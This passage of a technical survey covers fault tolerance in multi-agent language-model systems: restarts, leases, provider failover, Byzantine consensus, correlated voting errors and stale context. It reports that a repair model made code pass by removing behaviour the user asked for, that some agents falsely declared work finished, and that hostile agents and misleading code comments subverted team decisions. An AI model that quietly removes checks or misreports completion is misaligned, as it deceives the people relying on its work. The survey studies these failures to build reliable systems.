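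The published results come from a live demonstration. Zhan and colleagues restarted one of the managing agents and had it repeat a command from before the restart. The system rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases, with no false rejections. Checking a lease nearly always took less than 0.01 milliseconds because the check only compares stored values. In another part of the demonstration, the agents completed four of five ordinary requests. The fifth failed because the phone agent mistook one app icon for another.

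These figures support rejecting old commands, but Zhan and colleagues did not measure the transfer of a task to another agent. Such transfers may also be rare in a home like the one they tested, where each managing agent controls different devices. They tested only this home, which had four agents and about ten devices, and assumed that agents may crash but never send false information.

### Ways to have a replacement ready

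A replacement can start from scratch after a failure or be ready beforehand:

| Design | Before the failure | When an agent fails | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold restart | Only the saved state exists | A new agent starts and loads the state | The job waits in the meantime |
| Warm standby | A second agent is running and follows the records | It takes over the lease | Its context may be out of date |
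| Active replicas | Several agents do the same work at once | The others continue | Every copy costs money, and their results differ |

Active replicas suit ordinary servers, which stay identical if they receive the same requests in the same order. Copies of a language-model agent diverge even when they receive the same requests. For example, one may name a function `apply_code` and another `use_discount`. The system therefore has to choose one result before any copy changes the shared files, and a replica that takes over halfway cannot simply continue the other's plan.

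A warm standby may also help less with an agent than with a server. If noticing the crash takes 25 seconds and repeating the interrupted turn takes six minutes, starting the replacement a few seconds sooner makes little difference. Saving results frequently is often more useful, because the replacement then has less to repeat.

A supervision tree, a design from the programming language Erlang, can automate cold restarts. Each worker has a supervisor, which restarts it when it crashes, and supervisors have supervisors of their own. Every supervisor has a restart limit, for example three restarts in a minute, because restarting fixes only temporary faults. If a worker exceeds the limit, the supervisor shuts down its whole group and leaves the problem to the supervisor above.

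Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Wactorz*, applied the idea to agents that run for months next to cameras and sensors. A language model writes each agent's program, and a supervisor restarts only the agent that crashed, with its saved state. *Wactorz* has no hard restart limit, because most outages end eventually and an abandoned agent would stay down until somebody noticed. After repeated crashes, it waits longer before each restart, up to an hour. If an agent's code fails to compile, *Wactorz* reports the agent to the user instead of restarting it.

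If the same error keeps occurring, *Wactorz* sends the code and the error message to a model for repair. In the recorded demonstration, a user asked for an agent that counts the people a camera detects and divides the total by zero once it reaches 10. After the agent raised the error three times in four seconds, the model repaired the code, and the count continued with 11 and 12. However, the repaired program no longer divided by zero, which the user had explicitly asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues write that "a repair restores liveness, not intent". The change did no harm here, but a model could just as easily stop a payments agent from crashing by removing the check that raised the error. The demonstration was a single run, and Kasnesis and colleagues do not report how often repairs succeed.

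*Wactorz* can also move a running agent to another machine. It stops the agent, sends its state and waits for the new machine to confirm that the agent has started. If no confirmation comes, it tells the new machine to drop the agent and restarts the old copy. If the network loses both the confirmation and the order to drop the agent, both copies could run, which is another instance of the two generals' problem.

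Restarting only the failed agent can greatly reduce the share of runs that fail. In *LabourCrew*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents that answers questions about labour law in Bangladesh, with one agent arguing for the worker and another for the employer. When the agents ran in a plain sequence without a supervisor, 14.2% of runs failed. With a supervisor that isolates a failed agent and retries only that one, 1.0% failed. Some of the improvement may come from accepting incomplete results, because the team can still give an answer if one side's argument is missing.

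The best remedy also depends on the fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compared three responses to injected faults on 100 tasks. With only one recovery attempt allowed, 85.3% of runs succeeded with simple retries, 88.2% with a new plan, and 94.0% when the response was chosen by the type of fault, for example correcting a malformed request or refreshing old data. These tests mostly used scripted tools and fixed schedules of faults, which may make faults easier to classify than they are in practice.

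### When the orchestrator fails

The orchestrator replaces failed workers, so its own failure is harder to handle. In *HearthNet*, only the orchestrator, Rupert, can issue leases, and the paper describes no standby for it. If Rupert stops, the existing leases run out and no agent can change any device. This preserves safety but not liveness. The message broker runs on the same computer as Rupert, so one hardware fault would stop both.

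One solution is to keep all important state outside the orchestrator's memory. In its current service, Anthropic stores each session's log outside the harness. If a harness crashes, a new one loads the log using the session's number and continues after the last recorded event. The container with the agent's working files is also separate. If it fails, the model receives an error message, as it would for any failed tool call, and can request a new container. An orchestrator built this way can restart on any machine, as long as the log survives.

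Another solution is to run several copies of the orchestrator and have them elect a leader by consensus, which the next section covers. A replaced leader may only have been slow and could still send commands, so each new leader can receive a higher number than the last, which works like a fencing token. Workers remember the highest number they have seen and ignore commands with a lower one. Workers should also send results to a durable queue instead of directly to one copy, since a result sent to a dead orchestrator would be lost.

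We found no study in which researchers stopped the orchestrator of a language-model team during a run and measured the outcome. The earlier fault-injection studies that Zhou and colleagues list mainly damage messages, model replies and tool calls. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* describes a tool that does the same, and leaves coordination faults to later work.

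*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how to test a worker crash by raising an error in the middle of the worker's task and checking that the orchestrator gives the task to another worker. It reports no results. The test is also milder than a real crash, because a raised error alerts the orchestrator, while a machine that loses power sends nothing.

### What a replacement needs to know

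A new agent has none of its predecessor's context. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) deals with this problem in coding jobs that are too long for one context and need a series of agents. Anthropic found that some agents tried to do everything at once and ran out of context, leaving half-finished code without an explanation. Later agents sometimes saw that much of the work existed and wrongly declared the project finished.

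Its solution uses a first agent that only prepares the project. According to Anthropic, this agent leaves the following for its successors:

- a script that sets up the working environment
- a progress file
- a list of more than 200 features, each marked as passing or not
- a first commit in Git, which keeps a history of all later changes

Every later agent reads the progress file and the history, builds one feature, tests it and commits the result. It may change only each feature's pass/fail mark in the feature list, which makes it harder for an agent to finish early by deleting features it has not built.

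Those agents hand over at a planned moment, but a crashed agent has no chance to write a final note, so the progress file must be up to date after every step. The replacement also needs its own lease and the idempotency keys of requests that may still be in progress. In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026), a missed heartbeat automatically ends the old agent's lease, and a fixed rule determines whether a tool call already under way may finish. Zhu also notes that a log can show which files existed but cannot restore their contents, so the files need their own backup.

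Giving a replacement agent its predecessor's entire context can pass on the cause of the failure as well. If a misread error message sent the first agent into a loop, a successor with the same text may enter the same loop. Zhu prefers to pass on written records of the work instead of conversations, but the successor may then repeat an approach that failed before, unless the records mention it.

### Switching to another model provider

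Replacing an agent does not help if the model behind it is unavailable. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* reports such outages at least once or twice a quarter and describes how the company's own agents switch providers. Its software combines three methods:

- If a request to OpenAI fails, it sends the request to the same model on Microsoft's Azure service.
- If at least 40% of requests to OpenAI fail within 60 seconds, it sends all requests to Azure. It returns to OpenAI after 20 minutes if the service has recovered. Engineers call this a circuit breaker.
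- If an answer is slow, it sends a second request in parallel, uses whichever answer arrives first and cancels the other.

The third method is safe because a model's answer has no outside effect until the harness acts on it. Racing two whole agents, each with access to the refund tool, could refund a customer twice. Salesforce credits this design with 99.99% availability, but the company is reporting on its own product.

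In theory, spare copies raise availability quickly. If each of *n* copies works a fraction *a* of the time, at least one works a fraction 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n* of the time. With *a* = 0.99, a single copy is down for about 88 hours a year, and two copies are down together for 53 minutes.

The formula assumes that copies fail independently and that switching is instant. If half of each copy's downtime instead came from faults that affect the whole provider, two copies at that provider would be down together for about 44 hours a year, and a third copy would hardly help.

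Such shared faults occurred in 2026. According to the outage tracker Pingoru's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic reported errors on five models at once on 25 October, from the large Claude Mythos 5.1 to the small Haiku 5.5. Another tracker, outages.live's *Anthropic* (2026), carried a similar notice on 23 November. A team using a smaller Claude model as the backup for a larger one could have lost both on either day.

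During an outage on 29 September, errors began at 14:00 UTC, but the first public notice appeared at 14:21, according to Claude Status (2026), the site where Anthropic reports its outages. A system that relied on the status page would have reacted 21 minutes late. By 14:36, Anthropic had fixed the original fault and existing conversations mostly worked again, but a second fault still kept many users from starting new Claude Code sessions. A system that shut down a slow agent during that time might have been unable to start a replacement. Anthropic also warned that some messages from that hour might not have been saved, which is a good reason to keep a separate record of an agent's work.

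A backup from a different provider is less likely to fail at the same time, but it is usually a different model, and a harness that suits one model may not suit another. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers made the harness clear the context from time to time. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this and did not need the resets. A team that built its harness for Opus and switched to Sonnet in an emergency might therefore see agents stop early with no error message. The backup may also accept less text or expect tool calls in another format. Using the same model from a second provider, as Salesforce does, avoids most of these differences. If the backup is a different model, the team should test it on its usual tasks before an outage, including some that another model has left half finished.

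## Can agents agree, or outvote a faulty member?

Copies of an orchestrator can choose any leader, as long as they all choose the same one. Checkers have a harder task because their joint verdict must also be correct. Both groups can vote, but voting gives them different guarantees.

### How many members does a decision need?

In a consensus protocol, a decision is final once a quorum of members supports it. How quorums overlap determines how large the group must be.

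Suppose *n* members vote on whether to merge the discount feature, and up to *f* of them may crash. The group cannot wait for more than *n* − *f* votes, because the others may never arrive. Any two quorums must also share at least one member, or one part of the group could decide to merge while another decides to discard. Two quorums of *n* − *f* members share at least 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f* members, so guaranteeing an overlap requires *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

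A Byzantine member can tell one quorum "merge" and another "discard", so any two quorums must share at least one honest member. If up to *f* of the *n* members are Byzantine, the quorums must share at least *f* + 1 members. Two quorums of *n* − *f* members are only guaranteed to share *n* − 2*f*, so *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, which gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

| Faulty members | Group size for crashes | Quorum | Group size for Byzantine faults | Quorum |
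|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

With three members and one liar, two quorums of two may share only the liar. Prompt message delivery alone does not prevent this. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites a theorem that gives the same limit of 3*f* + 1 for a fully connected network in which all members act in step.

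### Agents that read an agreed log

Raft, a protocol from 2014, handles crash faults and is widely used. It divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. A server that hears nothing from a leader for a randomly chosen time starts a new term and asks the others for votes. Each server votes once per term and refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The leader adds each new command to its log and sends it to the other servers. Once a majority has stored the command, the leader commits it, and all servers carry out committed commands in the same order. The term number works like a fencing token, so servers reject messages from an old leader. The Fischer-Lynch-Paterson result means Raft cannot guarantee that an election ever ends, but random waiting times make repeated ties unlikely.

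Agents do not have to run the consensus protocol themselves. In etcd, a few ordinary servers run Raft, and an agent only submits entries and reads the result, for example to learn which worker holds the lease on the price file. The servers exchange short messages in a fixed format and process the same log in the same way, so the classical theory fits them well.

Agreement, like exactly-once delivery, does not guarantee that the content is correct. If the planner enters a discount of 50% instead of 15%, all the agents read the same wrong number.

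### Models that try to agree by talking

Some systems instead leave agreement to the models. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with a game in which the agents had no stake in the outcome. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid if all the agents held the same number and at least one had started with it.

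Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, although none of the agents was faulty. The rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16. Most of the other runs timed out without a decision, so liveness failures were much more common than safety failures.

Ordinary code can solve this game in one round. Every member sends its number to all the others, and everyone adopts the smallest. The models had no such rule, so they had to find a common number by guessing where the others would move.

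Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The larger one succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%, so the results may not predict how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. Qwen3-14B also did worse when its prompt included a warning that some agents might be malicious, reaching valid agreement in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% when the prompt did not mention malicious agents.

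Adding one hostile agent to eight honest ones sharply reduced the success rate, again mainly by preventing a decision. The hostile agent did this even though it had to send everyone the same message. In the classical theory, Byzantine faults are so hard to tolerate because a faulty member can tell different members different things.

Anand and Pappas gave a similar game to 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. In theory, a group can reach agreement if more than two-thirds of its members are honest, so 15 honest agents can tolerate seven hostile ones. But with six hostile agents, none of the 30 runs succeeded.

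They then added a filter, written in ordinary code, that removed the highest and lowest proposals before an honest agent saw them. It removed as many from each end as there were hostile agents, and the success rate rose to about 100%. When every agent was honest, removing six numbers from both ends raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, with ten runs per condition. That left each agent with only about three numbers, so the filter largely determined the outcome.

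The hostile agents in this experiment proposed extreme numbers, which the filter catches. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could get past it by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

### Choosing an answer when some members are hostile

A program can sort numbers and cut off the ends, but it cannot do this with plans or pieces of code. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, therefore use a second group of agents to turn answers into scores:

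1. Several workers answer the question independently.
2. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for example for factual accuracy and logical consistency.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the individual sets of scores.
4. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

When each evaluator gives an answer a single score, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 80, 84 and 86 points and two hostile ones give it 0, the average falls to 50, but the median only falls to 80.

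The scheme has no leader for an attacker to target. In the tests, the evaluators took about 221 seconds to agree however many were hostile, while simulated leader-based protocols took longer with each additional hostile leader. The scheme is designed to withstand almost half of the evaluators being hostile, instead of a third. This is possible because, unlike the overlap argument above, it assumes signed messages and a known limit on delays.

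In one example with eight honest evaluators, the scheme chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators present. With seven, it chose a hostile worker's answer, although honest evaluators were still the majority. The honest scores varied widely, which left room for manipulation. Honest evaluators gave one correct answer anywhere from 19 to 100 points, and a wrong answer ranked above two correct ones. Using the median limits the influence of hostile scores but cannot correct poor judgment by honest evaluators.

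On 100 exam questions, the scheme chose 71 correct answers, compared with 64 and 50 for two kinds of leader-based voting. However, Jo and Park did not run the leader-based systems; they assumed those systems would settle on the answer a third or half of the way down the quality ranking. This assumption largely determines the result.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which each agent scores the answers it receives, without separate evaluators. The agent discards a limited number that it rates below its own and revises its answer using the rest. The paper compares this with an earlier method that trusts agents' self-reported confidence, which a hostile agent can set to 100%.

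One test used four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol and three hostile agents on problems from a mathematics competition. The honest agents had solved every problem before discussion began, so a simple majority vote at that point would have been right every time, by four votes to three. After six rounds of discussion, the honest agents' majority answer was right on 10.0% of problems with the earlier method and 93.3% with the new one. Even the new method was therefore slightly less accurate than voting at the start.

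Discussion helped weak agents more than strong ones. On another set of mathematics problems, the two weak honest agents in a group of seven improved from about 43% to 60%, and the four strong ones from 68% to 71%. The method depends on how well each agent judges answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake.

The structure of the team also affects how much damage a bad member does. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. (The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical teams, 9.2% and 12.1%, depending on the method.)

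This ranking seems to contradict the experiments on lost messages by Zhou and colleagues, in which flat teams did far better than hierarchical ones. But in both studies, the best teams did better because they had a second version of the information. In the hierarchical teams that Huang and colleagues tested, several agents work on the same question and a higher-level agent compares their answers. In the lost-message experiments, the flat team had the spare path, while the hierarchical team had only one worker.

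Huang and colleagues also tested two remedies. A "challenger" is an added instruction that tells each agent to question what it receives, and an "inspector" is an extra agent that checks and corrects every message. One linear team solved 76.2% of programming problems normally and 43.3% with a faulty coder. The challenger raised this to 70.7% and the inspector to 74.4%. Using both raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

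These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with only one faulty agent at a time and an honest inspector. Reviewers in all six systems could also be misled into accepting faulty code when a comment next to the bug marked it as corrected.

### Can a majority outvote a model's mistakes?

Most wrong answers come from models that are not hostile. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Six Sigma Agent* that other agents can outvote such mistakes. Their system splits a job into small steps, has 5 to 13 agents carry out each step, and groups similar answers to find the most common one. They treat model errors as crash faults because the models do not try to defeat the vote, and conclude that 2*f* + 1 agents are enough to outvote *f* mistaken ones.

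A model error differs from a crash fault because the mistaken agent casts a wrong vote instead of no vote. The number 2*f* + 1 is still correct, but here the reason is that one trusted program collects all the votes, so no agent can tell different members different things, and *f* + 1 correct votes outnumber *f* wrong ones. The weak point is the assumption that no more than *f* agents are wrong at the same time.

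If five voters are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the probability that at least three are wrong is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9%. Now suppose that on 5% of tasks a shared cause, such as a misleading sentence in the instructions, leads all five to the same wrong answer. If each voter is still wrong 10% of the time overall and the remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 5.1% of tasks, and adding more voters cannot bring this below 5%.

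Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million steps for 13 agents that are each wrong 5% of the time. According to the paper's appendix, this figure comes from the formula for independent errors, so it is not a count of observed mistakes. (The formula actually gives about one per million.)

The paper also reports a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of models from different families, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the agents always fail together. Putting this value into the paper's formula for correlated errors gives an error rate of up to 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. The formula guarantees the target of 3.4 per million only if the correlation is below about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues concede that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share.

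### How often do models make the same mistake?

Measured correlations are usually much higher than 0.08. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

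Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a panel of nine models from seven families. If *k* voters have an average error correlation of *r*, their votes are worth about as much as those of *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent voters. On the main test, *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

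The main test asked whether one sentence follows from another. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed.

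*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a similar result for 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

| Test | Voters | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (Kohli, main test) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
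| The same task with other sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more likely? (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

A vote can still help a team that does not know which model is best for its task. To find out, the team would need a set of questions with known answers.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model fails at once, which the average correlation does not show. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no method that picks one of the models' answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy on this set. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere between 3.0% and 8.1%, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a mistake by all 67 models.

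A committee's error rate can approach zero even when its members' errors are correlated. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of tasks on which a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If shared causes make tasks harder but still leave each voter right more than half the time, a large enough committee will get them right. It needs many more voters than it would if their errors were independent, since with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

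Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because their errors can still be correlated. If two checkers with error rates *p* and *q* have an error correlation of *r*, both accept the same false claim with probability *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). If both error rates are 10%, this probability is 1% when the errors are independent and 3.7% when their correlation is 0.3. Halving both error rates at that correlation reduces the 3.7% to 1.7%.

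*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another measurement method, the rate of shared errors rose slightly. These figures come from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations, not from written answers. Diversity has a clearer benefit when the models are equally good, a case in which Chen found that a mixed group did better than a group with more strongly correlated errors.

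The number of votes required should also depend on whether it is worse to accept something wrong or to reject something right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) chooses this threshold by weighing the harm from each mistake, using a statistical model based on the votes of 28 language models. For the discount feature, the shop might require all five checkers to approve a change to the payment code but only three to approve a new button colour. A stricter threshold catches more of the errors that only some checkers make, but it cannot catch an error they all make.

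Voting works best against mistakes that one agent makes and the others don't. In one case described by Patel and colleagues, an agent added up an invoice column incorrectly and the others outvoted it. When the agents share a misunderstanding, adding another checker helps less than adding a new source of evidence, such as running the checkout code and comparing the price it charges with one that a person calculated by hand. Automated tests can also provide such evidence, unless a model with the same misunderstanding wrote them.

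## What goes wrong when an agent acts on stale information?

Information is stale when it no longer matches what it describes. If five checking agents read a price file at 10:00 and the price changes at 10:05, they can all agree on the old price. Retries and heartbeats don't catch this error, because no agent has crashed and no message has been lost. Voting doesn't catch it either, because every agent has the same outdated file.

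Liu and colleagues call a tool result stale if it is still in the agent's context but a new read of the same source would return something different. In their example, an agent that maintains a shop reads a configuration file that grants free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no, because its context still contains the old threshold.

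### How quickly does information go stale?

The risk depends on how long an agent works between reading and acting. If changes happen at random, once every *T* minutes on average, the chance of at least one change within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). For a file that changes every ten minutes on average, the chance is about 39% during a five-minute agent turn and 1 in 120,000 during a five-millisecond database transaction, as given in the first section. At a hundred operations a day, the file would change during one of the database program's transactions about once in three years, and during about 39 of the agent's turns each day.

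Agents also rely on many sources at once. If an agent has read 20 files, and each changes independently once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one changes within five minutes is about 15%. Real edits tend to come in bursts, so the risk is highest when several agents are working on the same feature.

Information can also be out of date when it arrives. Large services keep copies of a database in several places, and a copy may lag behind the original. *Consistency is the new latency*, a blog post from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, illustrates this with an invented flash sale. One agent sets the stock of an item to 500, but the copy in Mumbai is two seconds behind. Another agent reads the old value of 0 there and stops the sale. Some databases can make a reader wait until the copy has caught up, which prevents this error but slows down every such read.

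### Repairing the context

Concord, the system that Liu and colleagues built, treats a tool result as a cached copy that has to follow its source:

1. When a tool result enters an agent's context, Concord records where it came from, which version the agent read and which part, such as a range of lines.
2. When the source changes, Concord looks up every result that came from it, including results held by other agents. It marks a result as stale only if the change overlaps the part the agent read.
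3. If the change is small, Concord replaces the old text in the context. If it is large, Concord removes the old text and requires the agent to read the source again.

They tested it on 40 questions that an agent could answer from a small folder of documents. Each folder started with at least one false statement. The researchers then restored the correct text, usually as soon as the agent had read the file, so the agent could still have the false statement in its context while the file on disk was right. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 40:

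| What happens after the file changes | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The agent gets a notice that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent must view the old and new text before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord repairs the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The bare notice helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 reread it in 18 of 40 runs and answered correctly in 17 of them, but it answered correctly in only 6 of the other 22. Making the agent view the changes worked better but took many extra steps. Across the three models, Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than this method and slightly fewer than doing nothing.

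The perfect score comes from a race that Liu and colleagues constructed. They timed each file to change before the agent answered, usually right after it had read the file. The prototype watches only one editing tool, so it would miss edits by other programs. The questions came from a public collection, so the models may have learned some answers in training, which would make every method look better. The test shows that repairing the context works once the system has detected a change, but not how often it would detect one in practice.

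### Do agents look again on their own?

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice a change without such a system. In one task, an agent booked a clinic appointment, and the session's location changed after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 runs when the confirmation page showed no extra information. With a reminder to check and a link to the record, it succeeded in 2 of 16. When the page showed the current location, it succeeded in 15.

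In another task, the agent approved insurance claims, and the policy's payment limit changed after the agent had read it. Opus 5 succeeded in all 10 runs without help. When the approval page showed the current policy again, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 1 to 9 successes out of 10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 5. Opus may have done so much better here than in the clinic test because the instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval. Kadu and colleagues warn against ranking the models from these results, since the set-ups differed and the samples were small. But in the clinic test, showing the agent the current value when it had to decide worked much better than reminding it to look for that value.

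To approve a claim correctly, an agent that had already worked out the amount had to see the new limit and recalculate. The right amount was the claim minus the customer's own share, capped at the current limit.

### Fresh facts, stale plan

Concord replaces outdated text but not the summaries, plans and decisions that an agent has made from it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured the effect of leaving outdated conclusions in memory on 462 questions. When the researchers corrected a fact but kept an old conclusion drawn from it, 90.7% of the answers were right. Removing the conclusion too raised this to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the drop in accuracy came from the conclusion and not from the extra text.

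Outdated conclusions are harder to spot when one agent plans and another acts. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, give the example of a planner that reads version 3 of a customer's requirement and stores a plan to ship the order. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4 of the requirement but leaves the plan unchanged. A second agent, the executor, loads the latest versions of both the requirement and the plan. Because it follows the plan, which is still based on version 3, it ships a cancelled order.

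They therefore distinguish two properties. An action has observation currency if the executor's copies of the relevant inputs match the current versions. It has derivation currency if the versions from which the planner made the plan match the current ones. An action can have either property without the other:

| Case | Version behind the plan | Version the executor holds | Current version | Observation currency | Derivation currency |
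|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping example | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes | No |
| New plan, but the executor's own copy is old | 4 | 3 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Both up to date | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

An agent with an outdated plan sometimes acts correctly if it also has the current facts. In 30 exploratory runs without any check, 25 executors had both the new requirement and a plan based on the old one. Ten of them acted correctly, and 15 followed the plan. Chen and colleagues defined this measure only after looking at the runs, so they treat the result as motivation for their main experiments.

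Their system, PlanFence, checks both kinds of currency before a protected action, such as shipping an order:

1. When the planner stores a plan, ordinary code attaches the exact identifier of every input version that the planner received.
2. When the executor is ready to act, PlanFence follows these links back from the plan to the inputs that the developer has declared relevant. If the plan came from a review of the requirement, PlanFence goes through the review to the requirement itself.
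3. It asks the owner of each input, the only agent allowed to change it, for the identifier of the current version.
4. If the version behind the plan, the executor's copy and the current version are all the same, the action may go ahead.
5. If they differ, PlanFence fetches any input the executor lacks and requests a new plan, which it checks in the same way.
6. If the new plan also fails, or if a link is missing or an owner does not answer, PlanFence blocks the action.

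The check only compares identifiers, so no model has to judge whether the plan still makes sense, but a bad plan can also pass.

### Why the plan has to carry its own history

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server through which agents read and write shared state. The server logs which version of each item an agent has read, and refuses the agent's write if any of those items has changed since. In Khan's example, two agents read version 3 of a database description and write a migration script and some tests for it. Meanwhile, a third agent changes the description to version 4, which specifies a different kind of database. The server rejects the script and the tests, and the two agents have to redo them. In an experiment on planning data pipelines, 590 of 639 writes relied on outdated reads without this check, and none of 638 did with it.

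The log records only what its own agent read, so it is of little use after a handover. In the shipping example, the executor has read only version 4, so its log contains nothing about version 3. When Chen and colleagues gave S-Bus only the executor's log, it detected none of 30 stale plans. When they also supplied the input versions each plan was based on, the same checking rule detected all 30. PlanFence recovered those versions from the plan's links and detected the conflict in all 29 trials that started properly.

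They then ran teams of five agents, all using a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, on 30 tasks involving reservations, orders and software deployment. The requirement changed once in each task, after the planner had finished.

| Method | Correct first action | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh the facts after the executor has chosen its action | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Refresh the facts before the executor chooses | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
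| PlanFence | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Refreshing the facts after the executor had made its choice could not work, because nothing made it reconsider. Refreshing them earlier led to the right action in 28 tasks, but an auditor later in the chain still read the old requirement and issued a wrong correction. PlanFence avoided this by passing the validated inputs to the auditor.

Chen and colleagues did not test a team in which every agent refreshes its facts before acting, so these results don't prove that refreshing is useless. A central store that kept the same links also completed all 30 tasks, which suggests that the record of each plan's inputs made the difference, wherever the system kept it.

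### Announce every change, or check before acting?

An executor can learn the current versions in two ways. The owner of an input can announce each change to all the other agents, or the executor can ask the owner just before it acts. Chen and colleagues compare the amounts of data this takes. Let *ρ* be the number of changes per protected action, *N* the number of agents and *a* the cost of one announcement to one agent. Let *d* be the number of inputs an action depends on, *q* the cost of asking about one of them, and *ν* the number of rounds of checking per action. Then:

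- Announcing costs about *ρ*(*N* − 1)*a* per action.
- Checking costs about *νdq* per action.
- The two are equal when *ρ* = *νdq* / ((*N* − 1)*a*).

Suppose a team has five agents, each action depends on one input and needs one round of checking, and a question uses four times the resources of an announcement to one agent. The threshold is then one change per action. Announcing uses fewer resources than checking when changes are less frequent than that, and more when they are more frequent. With nine agents, the threshold falls to one change per two actions, because each announcement has to reach eight agents instead of four. With five agents and two inputs per action, it rises to two changes per action.

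The measured delays followed the same pattern. The tests replayed recorded model decisions over a simulated mobile connection:

| Changes per action | Delay, announcing | Delay, checking | Data, announcing | Data, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms | 5.8 KiB | 5.8 KiB |
| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms | 11.6 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms | 23.5 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms | 65.8 KiB | 8.1 KiB |

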